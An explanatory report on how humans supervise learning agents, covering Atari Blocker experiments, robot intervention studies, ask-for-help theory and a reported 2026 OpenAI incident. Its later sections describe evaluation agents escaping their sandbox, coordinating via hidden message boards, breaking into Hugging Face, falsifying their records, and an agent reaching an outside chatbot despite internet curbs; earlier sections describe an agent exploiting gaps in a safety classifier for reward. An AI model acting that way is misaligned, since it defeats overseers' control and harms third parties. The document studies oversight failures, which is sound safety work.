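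The ratio $\rho$ grows as dangers become rarer, and the rarest danger largely determines the total supervision time. Suppose an agent attempts one kind of catastrophe once in 166 observations and another, equally simple kind once in 100,000. The overseer collects examples of both at the same time and has enough of the common kind after 4.4 hours, but needs about 110 days to collect enough of the rare kind.

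Some dangers also appear only late in training. In all three Atari games, the chosen catastrophes could happen from the start. Saunders and colleagues estimate that if the overseer had been needed until the agent reached the second level of Road Runner, the work would have grown by orders of magnitude, because the overseer would have had to watch the whole first level before seeing any examples. An agent learning a trade or how to get around a city will often pose the same problem, since it meets difficult situations only once it is skilled enough to reach them.

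### How long a clean record has to be

The formula gives the time needed to train a Blocker. An overseer who only wants to know whether the agent is now safe enough to leave alone needs a different minimum amount of time, set by statistics.

Suppose the agent fails with an unknown probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

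$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that an agent attempts a catastrophe less than once in 100,000 actions, a person has to see 300,000 actions without an attempt. At 0.8 seconds each, this takes 67 hours. If the agent makes one attempt in that time, the upper bound on its attempt rate after $n$ actions rises to about $4.7/n$, and the person needs to see about 470,000 actions in all. To show a rate below one in ten million, the person would have to watch for 6,700 hours without seeing an attempt, which is more than three working years.

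This calculation assumes that every trial tests the same agent under the same conditions. An update can bring back a forbidden move, as it did in Pong, so strictly speaking the count starts again whenever the policy changes. Even if the agent is no longer updated, the conditions may change, and a clean record on quiet roads is weak evidence of how the agent will behave on busy ones.

### What robot studies have measured

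Robot trainers report far smaller figures than these. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) improved the performance of a wheeled robot with an arm on three tasks, using 25, 30 and 40 minutes of practice. Human interventions made up no more than a fifth of the data. The robot's success rate rose from 50% to 95% at placing an object and from 45% to 90% at sweeping up litter. The longest task, picking up an object and then placing it, took the most practice, and the robot still succeeded in only 40% of tests, up from 22.5%.

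Supervising these robots took little human time, mainly because the operators had a more modest goal. They had to teach the robot and keep it out of trouble, but they did not have to collect examples of every danger or certify a failure rate of one in 100,000. The robot also started with a policy that worked part of the time.

The share of interventions is also a poor measure of the operator's working time. In the 40-minute task, a fifth of the data corresponds to about eight minutes of steering, but someone had to be ready to step in during the other 32. The eight people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues also supplied about a fifth of the data, some 40,000 of 200,000 recorded steps. Operators spend most of their time watching, so a method that only makes interventions rarer saves little of that time. *UniIntervene* (2026), in which a program takes over most of the corrections, reports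 57% fewer human interventions than comparable systems. Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, so a person still has to be available.

### Calling the person only when needed

The overseer could save more time by doing something else until the agent asks for help. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that in Montezuma's Revenge the overseer could leave while the agent explores rooms it has already visited, and return when it is about to enter a new one. The agent would then need a rule for when to call the overseer.

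Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, base the rule on familiarity. Before each step, their agent looks at its immediate surroundings and counts how many times it has already asked for help there. If the count is $f$, it asks again with probability

$$(p_{\text{guid}})^f$$

where $p_{\text{guid}}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In a new place $f$ is 0, so the agent always asks. With $p_{\text{guid}} = 0.5$, it asks half the time after one earlier question and about 3% of the time after five. With $p_{\text{guid}} = 0.99$, it takes 69 questions in the same surroundings before the probability falls to a half.

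When the agent asks its human "parent" for guidance, it offers two possible actions. The parent can pick one, accept either or reject both. The agent stores the answer and trains its policy directly to predict what the parent prefers, so it can learn that an action is bad without trying it. The parent can also compare recorded clips of the agent's behaviour afterwards.

Frye and Feige tested this in a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into water. They trained it from scratch 1,000 times with each method. The table shows the average numbers of deaths and questions before the agent found the best policy.

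| Method | Deaths | Questions before acting | Clip comparisons afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none | none |
| Feedback afterwards only | 47 | none | 51 |
| Parenting, $p_{\text{guid}} = 0.5$ | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, $p_{\text{guid}} = 0.99$ | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

With about 50 answers from the parent, the agent died 47 times when the answers came after the event and less than once on average when they came before it. The timing of human attention mattered far more here than the amount. Even with answers beforehand, the agent sometimes died, presumably on steps it took without asking.

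However, no human took part. Frye and Feige programmed the parent, which calculated the value of each action exactly, without error, fatigue or delay. They therefore counted questions, not human hours. The number of questions needed also rises quickly with the size of the problem. In another grid world, where the agent had to water a garden of 13 plants, they allowed it 4,000 questions. In a third, an agent needed fewer questions in new surroundings if it had already learned from a parent in similar ones, so a manufacturer could do part of the supervision before the product reaches its owner.

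### A limit on how often the robot may call

A robot may need help even with a familiar action if the action requires precision. A robot that feeds people may have brought a spoon to someone's mouth many times, but that is still when it is most likely to need help. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the robot call a person either when the situation is unfamiliar or when the robot is likely to fail. The method is imitation learning, in which the robot copies a person's actions and receives no rewards, but a reinforcement learner could use similar rules.

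The robot calls if its situation is novel. To measure novelty, the researchers train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the person's demonstrations. Where the copies propose very different actions, the demonstrations have given the robot little to go on. The robot also calls if its situation is risky. For this it learns an estimate $\hat{Q}_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a)$ of its chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less, and defines

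$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}_{\mathcal{G}}(s,a)$$

The person sets a target rate of calls for help, for example 1% of all steps. The algorithm then sets its novelty and risk thresholds so that 1% of the situations the robot has met so far exceed each one. In a simulated task in which an arm had to thread a ring over a cylinder, novelty caused calls in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. Each rate was close to the target, but together they were nearly double it.

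A call also costs more than the time spent on the correction, since the person has to drop other work and later return to it. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

In this formula $C$ is the number of calls per episode (not the total cost, as in HIRL), $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of actions the person takes per call. In the ring task with ThriftyDAgger, the person stepped in 0.88 times and took 43.6 actions per training episode. With a rival method, in which the person watches throughout and decides when to step in, the person stepped in 1.49 times but took only 20.3 actions per episode. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if $L$ is more than about 38 time steps. But the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which only the rival method requires.

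The researchers then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. When no robot was calling, participants played a card-matching game that stood in for their other work. In 350 time steps, the robots finished 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 when participants had to watch all three continuously and had no game to play. This is good evidence that a robot's calls can direct a person's attention better than the person can when watching several robots. It also shows that a small budget is a poor guide to workload. Participants controlled a robot for 179 of the 350 steps, so three robots that rarely called still took up about half of one person's time.

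With a person on call, a real surgical robot using the method threaded a cable around four pegs in all 15 tests. This result is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

### What theory can promise

These experiments leave open whether an agent could ever ask less and less and still remain safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat this as a mathematical question. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The quantity $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability that the step passes without a catastrophe, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

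$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent never sees these probabilities and can learn only from the mentor. It does well if its chance of survival comes close to the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking its mentor for help falls to zero is almost sure to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. To see why, suppose all situations lie along a line divided into many short sections, each with its own correct action, and the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the correct action in the next. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

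It becomes possible under three assumptions. There must be a mentor who answers whenever asked and follows a fixed policy. That policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough for an agent to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do no lasting harm. And what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

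Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $L$ is a constant. If an agent in situation $x$ uses the advice it received in $x'$, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers and usually follows it. It asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. It also occasionally asks at random to improve the policy. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each one can be. As $T$ grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking approaches zero.

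The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is, and Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to build an application if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some steps cannot be undone and nobody resets the environment. This setting is much closer to a live environment than most reinforcement learning theory, which generally assumes that an agent can recover from any error.

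However, the number of questions per step falls very slowly. Over $T$ steps, the total grows at most as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the 2024 paper and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the 2025 paper, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table shows both bounds for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions $n$ | Questions, 2024 bound | Questions, 2025 bound |
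|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

With ten dimensions, even under the better bound, the agent can ask questions on more than half of all steps, and halving that share would take about four million times as many steps. These are worst-case limits, and an agent in an orderly environment may need far fewer questions. But the theory doesn't guarantee that supervision will come to take little human time within any period that matters to a developer.

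### Dangers the agent does not recognise

All of these methods fail when the agent does not recognise a new danger, because it then does not ask for help. The Parenting agent judges familiarity by the four squares around it, so it will treat a new danger as familiar if those squares look the same as before. In ThriftyDAgger, the copies of the policy all learn from the same demonstrations and may agree on a wrong action. Its designers trust the risk estimate only in situations close to those they trained it on.

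The difficult part of the theory is measuring the distance between situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which would normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, however, an agent that compared only sizes would treat the two as alike and apply the advice for one to the other. A description that placed the spots far apart would have to include the jump in risk, which the agent does not know about. The agent does not need the full description if it can detect unfamiliar situations, but the researchers concede that even detecting them is "far from trivial".

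Overlooking dangers can also make an agent seem to need little supervision, because it calls for help less often. Calls may also fall because the agent has learned its task, and a person can't tell which has happened from the number of calls alone. Random spot checks can reveal overlooked dangers, but slowly. If the agent overlooks a danger that comes up once in 100,000 steps and a person checks 1% of steps at random, the person will see it about once in ten million steps. By then, the agent will have met it unsupervised about 99 times.

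## Which harms can an overseer fail to recognise?

An overseer, like an agent, can miss a danger. Even a person who checks every action carefully may allow a harmful one because nothing about it seems wrong at the time.

### When the last moment is too late

In Pong, an overseer can keep the paddle out of its forbidden strip by looking one step ahead, but the error that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost. Saunders and colleagues call catastrophes like the lost point "non-local" and note that preventing them takes much more understanding of the environment.

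Working backwards from the catastrophe makes the difference exact. Let $D_0$ be the set of catastrophic states, and leave chance aside. The states in which nothing can avert the catastrophe any more then follow step by step:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\,s : \text{every action in } s \text{ leads into } D_k\,\}$$

An agent in any of these sets can no longer avoid the catastrophe, even if it is still many steps away. When the catastrophe is the paddle entering the strip, the sets never grow beyond $D_0$, because one step outside the strip there is always a move that leads away from it. When the catastrophe is losing a point, the sets include every position in which the paddle is too far away to reach the ball before it passes. The overseer has to keep the agent out of this whole region, but only the positions shortly before the catastrophe look dangerous.

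An overseer needs to know the task well to recognise when harm can no longer be avoided. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. On ice, where they might slow it by only 1, it needs about 97 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead, the car can stop in time on a dry road but not on ice. An overseer who doesn't know about the ice can't tell that it is already too late to brake.

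Whether a position can still be saved also depends on the skill of the player, so an overseer who only blocks single actions has to predict how well the agent will play from there. HIRL's yes-or-no labels add another difficulty. After a lost point, the overseer would have to guess which of several hundred moves deserved the "no", and the Blocker would then learn from that guess.

The HIRL experiments used only locally avoidable catastrophes, even in Road Runner, so their results are not evidence of how well people prevent non-local ones.

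### What makes people step in

Robot studies give some idea of what people notice and how well they respond. In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people with experience of steering robots watched a simulated arm through two camera views, one of the whole workspace and one of the gripper, and could take over with a hand controller. They tended to do so when the robot stopped making progress.

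The researchers then checked whether the person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take, again using the value estimates of a separately trained expert. It was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so at the low end people did little better than chance.

A second measure compares how far each action leaves the robot from its goal. If $n(s,a)$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the expert's action, the score is

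$$\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Human corrections averaged 3.16, while human demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 1.91. People were apparently worse at correcting a robot than at doing the task from the start, perhaps because a takeover begins in whatever awkward position the robot has reached. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from its goal than it began.

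These figures probably make people look worse than they are. The expert is a trained program, and a person who grasps an object from the left may score poorly simply because the program grasps it from the right. The scores also measure speed, not safety. Pulling the arm back from a fragile object slows the task, but it may be what a careful overseer should do.

The finding about stalled progress matters more for safety. A person who waits for the robot to get stuck will catch a gripper that keeps missing a can, but may not react to a robot that moves quickly and steadily towards something it should not touch. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test this, because nothing in their simulation could be harmed. The finding may also partly reflect the participants' task, which was to step in when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

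Even stalled progress predicts takeovers poorly. The researchers built a simulated overseer that steps in when progress stalls, and tested it on recordings not used to build it. It anticipated 61% of the real interventions, but people had intervened at only 17.5% of the moments it picked out. That is about twice as good as random guessing, and better than a simulated overseer that reacts to single bad actions, as RLIF's does. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, both RLIF and HIL-SERL failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Both had done well with real operators in their developers' experiments, so the low step limit may partly explain the failures.

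Taking over is harder still when the robot has a human shape. In *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with dexterous hands, a supervisor paused the robot when it seemed about to fail. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment, then matched their posture to the robot's as closely as possible and took control. Even highly skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled the hand back or spent time adjusting to the robot's position. The robot stood still while they got ready, and the researchers later cut this pause from the recordings. Such a pause does no harm in a task with a whiteboard, but a robot holding up a patient could not stop so easily.

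### Imperfect help is still help

One reply is that a learner can benefit from corrections without having to believe all of them. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, uses them as hints about where to explore. It adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for each step on which the person acted, and keeps two value estimates. The one that guides the robot moves towards

$$r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{person acted}] + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

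where $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the robot's next action, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the person acted and 0 otherwise. The other estimate, $Q_{\text{task}}$, learns from the task reward alone. With a single estimate, the bonus would spread back to the situations just before a takeover, and the robot would come to value the very fumbling that made the person step in. With two estimates, the bonus stays with the corrected steps and loses its influence as takeovers become rarer.

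Q-OIL was tested against a similar method that has no bonus and combines ordinary reinforcement learning with some copying of the corrections. A two-armed robot had to push a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 tests with Q-OIL and in none with the other method. The person was in control for 18.1% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the other method. The robot also had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. Each method had only ten tests on this task, and the robot succeeded in seven with Q-OIL and three with the other method.

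*ROVE* also sorts good corrections from bad. It trains a value estimate $V$ and looks at the error $u = \hat{V} - V$, where $\hat{V}$ is the value that the recorded outcome suggests. The training loss is

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big|\,u^2$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, good and bad surprises count equally, but at $\tau = 0.9$, an outcome better than expected counts nine times as much as one equally far below expectation. The estimate is therefore weighted towards the best recoveries in the data, and the robot learns to favour actions that score well on that estimate. Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rose from 9 in 20 attempts to 16 in 20 at wiping marks off a whiteboard, and from 17 in 30 to 26 in 30 at putting bread into a toaster. A robot that only copied the operators' corrections did worse on both tasks than one that had never seen a correction, and it often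 picked up the operators' hesitation.

So a learner can do well with a mediocre teacher. This does not make the teacher an adequate guard. The learner has thousands of corrected steps to draw on, and good advice can outweigh bad. A guard has to succeed every time. If an overseer recognises each catastrophic action with probability $q$, and the agent attempts $m$ of them, the chance of stopping them all is

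$$q^m$$

assuming that the misses are independent. With the 120 catastrophic examples from Pong, an overseer who catches 99% of such attempts has only about a 30% chance of catching them all. For a 95% chance, the overseer could miss no more than about one in 2,300. Averaging over many corrections can't repair a single miss, because the damage has already happened.

Stopping a robot arm takes less skill than completing its task, so someone who gives poor corrections may still be good at preventing harm. But they have to recognise the danger first, which is harder when the agent seems to be making good progress.

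### Users who see only the result

Progress is especially hard to judge when the agent's output is long or technical. Cursor's programming model, Composer, learns from how users respond to the code it has written. Users can easily see that a program doesn't run, but they are much less likely to spot a security hole or a shortcut that makes the program hard to change later. If they accept such code, their approval can teach Composer to write more of it.

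A flaw of this kind is non-local in the sense used for Pong, because the decisive step comes long before the visible damage. At Cursor's fastest pace of release, a flaw that takes a week to appear is more than 30 versions old by then. The person who finds it may not be the one who accepted the code, and it is hard to tell from a complaint about a crash today which of last week's edits caused it.

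Each user also sees only their own session, so Composer's broken commands would look like an ordinary mistake to any one user. Somebody had to look across many sessions to recognise that the model had learned to produce them. Cursor's engineers could do that, but they could not block the commands one by one.

### The July 2026 evaluation incident

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of people missing a harm in progress. In July 2026, it was testing how well agents built on language models and trained partly by reinforcement learning could find and exploit weaknesses in software. These agents write commands that a computer then carries out. They were supposed to work alone, without internet access, but they communicated with one another, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

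The incident happened during an evaluation, but the behaviour had appeared earlier in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that helped produce the main model involved. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to try similar things in July.

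The dates in the table come from that post and from the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents, during training | No response reported |
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity and messages between agents |
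| 27 June | Set off a security alert during an evaluation | Investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, began an investigation and started stopping evaluations |
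| 20 July | | Linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in |

The alert that led to the agents' discovery came eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. The agents had needed less than 13 hours to get from one of those servers to administrator-level control in several groups of machines. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

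The people who responded to the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, found that agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. They seem to have taken this for a side effect of a test in which agents were supposed to attack software. On 5 July, the responders found and repaired much more serious damage, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or what it meant. The repairs erased the message board, and the agents built another within days.

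Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. Different people had each seen part of the problem, and each part had an innocent explanation, so closer watching alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

### More activity than anyone can read

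The amount of activity made the pattern harder to see. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation by two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research.

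That is one message or file every six seconds, day and night. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly five working weeks to read them all, and would learn only what the agents had told one another. The investigators also had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. An overseer trying to follow the attack live would have faced the same difficulty with less time.

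An overseer who judges an agent by its record can miss a harm if the agent has altered that record. The agents whose records METR evaluated wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to alter their records. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated, all of them on a small scale.

An overseer could also mistake the agents' persistence for diligence. For 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, no OpenAI model had ever found a correct answer, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR, many of these tasks were unintentionally impossible. When a robot arm faces an impossible task, it gets stuck and the person watching it takes over. These agents kept trying new things, so an overseer who stepped in only when they stalled would have let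 them continue for a long time.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem in another model, which the company had trained for long tasks and put into limited internal use. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and some of its failures were of kinds that tests before the internal release had not caught. Staff recognised the problem only by letting the model work for long enough to cause it. OpenAI then paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

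Programs that read the agents' written reasoning might have detected the July activity sooner. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after the event, during an investigation in which researchers had tuned monitors to this behaviour. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had judged it differently from the alert on 27 June.

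### A training run that did not stop

In June, the evaluation continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. After the incident, OpenAI changed its procedure, as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also describes. Responders now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they must pause the run. This is a sensible response to harms that people are slow to recognise, because an overseer no longer has to understand a strange event fully before acting on it.

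While it tightened its controls, OpenAI also paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code, as well as reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

The next known failure came on 20 September, this time in a training run. An agent had to find information about a person using a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it found a way to reach a public chatbot outside OpenAI and sent it a test question, then 18 more questions. Fourteen of the 18 contained clues from the task, and the other four asked for ways to reach more of the internet. As in the Atari games, the agent acted despite a penalty. The reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI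 pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which carries a news-agency account of OpenAI's report.

The harm was far smaller than in July, and recognition was much faster. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system took 15 minutes to flag the breach. The engineers had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the limit OpenAI had set in August for its most severe alerts.

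OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had closed the gap, confirmed the fix and tested the system further.

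## Can a trained program take over from the overseer?

In HIRL, the Blocker permanently takes over from the overseer. It is a classifier that labels each action the agent proposes as "catastrophic" or "safe". Saunders and colleagues used a small neural network designed for images, which takes the game screen and the proposed action as input and outputs a score $f(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. They train it to give high scores to the actions the overseer blocked and low scores to the others. They then test it on decisions kept out of the training data, and the overseer leaves once the network does well on them.

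### Where to set the threshold

Someone still has to decide how high a score should stop an action. The Blocker stops every action for which

$$f(s,a) > \tau$$

where the designer chooses the threshold $\tau$. A low threshold lets few catastrophes through but also stops many harmless actions. The figures below are invented to illustrate this. They assume 10,000 proposed actions, of which 60 are catastrophic, roughly the proportion in the Pong experiment.

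| Threshold $\tau$ | Catastrophes missed (of 60) | Harmless actions stopped (of 9,940) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1,500 |

A designer who can't accept any catastrophe would choose a threshold of 0.01 and lose 15% of the harmless actions. If the threshold were much lower, the agent might receive penalties for so many good moves that it never learned the task. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn.

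Even the last row is limited evidence. By the $3/n$ bound for clean records, a Blocker that misses none of 60 catastrophes may still have a miss rate of 5%. The Pong overseer supplied only 120 catastrophic examples, so even a perfect score on all of them would not have ruled out a miss rate of 2.5%.

The Blocker also needs an action to send in place of a catastrophic one. Ideally it would learn this from the overseer too, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong, the Blocker always sends "up". In Space Invaders, it sends the agent's own move without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent receives a penalty and has to choose again, but the Blocker never stops the action with the lowest score, so the agent always has a move left. If every move is catastrophic, one still goes through.

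In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe. The researchers then used the same Blocker, without retraining it, on agents with different networks, on one with a different learning algorithm, and on one that they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. It stopped every attempt, and all the agents could still master the game. One person's four hours of labelling can therefore protect many agents. But Pong is close to the easiest case, because whether an action is catastrophic depends only on where the paddle is and which way it is about to move. The agent rewarded for entering the strip had also learned to do so before it encountered the Blocker, so it had no practice in getting past the Blocker.

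### The corner in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that runs from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. The researchers counted losing a life on Level 1 as a catastrophe. A player can easily avoid this by running away, but an agent that dies at exactly the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Reinforcement learners are known to discover this and die repeatedly to earn more points.

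The first Blocker stopped the usual version of the trick. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes when the Blocker failed in ways that did not raise the agent's score. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to die. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the position was unlike anything in its training data. The death rate rose to nearly 0.005 per frame, the rate for an agent with no supervision.

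The penalty did not help, because HIRL applies it only when the Blocker blocks an action. When the Blocker misses a catastrophe, the agent receives no penalty and keeps any reward the game gives. In Road Runner, exploiting these misses earned large rewards.

Saunders and colleagues then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for labelling mistakes. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Checking all 20,000 frames would have taken over four hours at the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong. They saved time partly by looking for frames where the Blocker's output differed from the label. This method finds mistakes quickly, but it can't find those the Blocker has already learned to reproduce.

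The overseers made enough mistakes to matter, even though they had defined the catastrophe themselves. Labels from tired operators in a harder task would probably be worse.

The retrained Blocker allowed one death in every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 in 16 million. An unsupervised agent would die about 80,000 times in the same period. This fiftyfold reduction is valuable if failures only scratch a robot's gripper, but it is far from enough if each one kills a person.

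### Why an agent that explores finds the gaps

Suppose that in any one frame, exploration has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of leading the agent into a gap in the Blocker's training. The chance that it has found the gap after $n$ frames is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the trained program has a gap that comes up on average once in five million frames, the chance that the agent meets it at least once reaches 96% after 16 million frames. The agent learns to avoid the missed catastrophe if it lowers the score, but if it raises the score, the learning algorithm makes the same action more likely, and misses that were rare become frequent.

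Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. The agent can defeat the Blocker without a plan, just by trying actions and repeating those that earn reward. A test on held-out examples can't measure how serious this will be, because it reflects how often a beginner came near each gap, not how much reward an agent could get from a gap it has found. In Pong, entering the strip earned no reward, so the ordinary agent had no incentive to return to any gap it might have found.

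Distribution shift, a change between the situations a model was trained on and those it later meets, causes misses even when nothing rewards them. The Blocker learns from a beginner's games, and the agent later reaches places that no beginner reaches. Let $m_0$ be the miss rate for familiar catastrophes, $m_1$ the rate for new kinds, and $w$ the share of attempts that are new. The overall miss rate is

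$$(1-w)\,m_0 + w\,m_1$$

If the Blocker misses 0.1% of familiar catastrophes and half of new ones, its overall miss rate rises from 0.1% to about 5% when a tenth of the attempts are new, even though the Blocker has not changed.

Supervision can distort the training data too. In Space Invaders, the agent begins each game on the left. After the overseer blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. For many games it never went under the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that collecting examples for them would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games in the centre or on the right, which is easier to do in a game than on a road.

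*Safety critics*, which estimate how dangerous an action is likely to be, have a similar weakness. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics that learn from a very cautious policy, which may never pick up a bag, for example, but must then judge a robot that is dragging the bag across a table. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that its own critic classified a "non-negligible fraction" of unsafe actions as safe. In two of its tasks, the agent caused no violations during testing, so the critic's miss rate could not be calculated, and the agent's clean record is little evidence that the critic works.

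### Bringing the person back

As one repair, Saunders and colleagues propose recalling the overseer whenever the agent starts to reach new situations and retraining the Blocker on the new labels. This might have worked in Road Runner, since the top of the screen looks different from the rest. However, somebody would have had to remain on call throughout the 12 to 24 hours of automated supervision, and the Blocker would not alert them to a new danger that it failed to detect.

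*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey, compares letting operators choose when to step in with having a program call them, and finds that neither approach has been shown to detect every unsafe state. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that ThriftyDAgger estimates the risk of failing the task, not the risk of physical harm, so a robot about to finish its job by sweeping a glass off the table might never call the operator.

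### Better examples of danger

A person can deliberately produce examples of dangerous situations instead of waiting for the agent to get into them. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, did this in the racing game Assetto Corsa, which they could not speed up. An instructor alternated between driving normally and driving along the edge of the road or off it. From these recordings, a *safety network* learned to score each situation from −1 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). Whenever the score fell below a threshold, a second policy, trained to imitate about two hours of human driving, took over until the car was out of danger.

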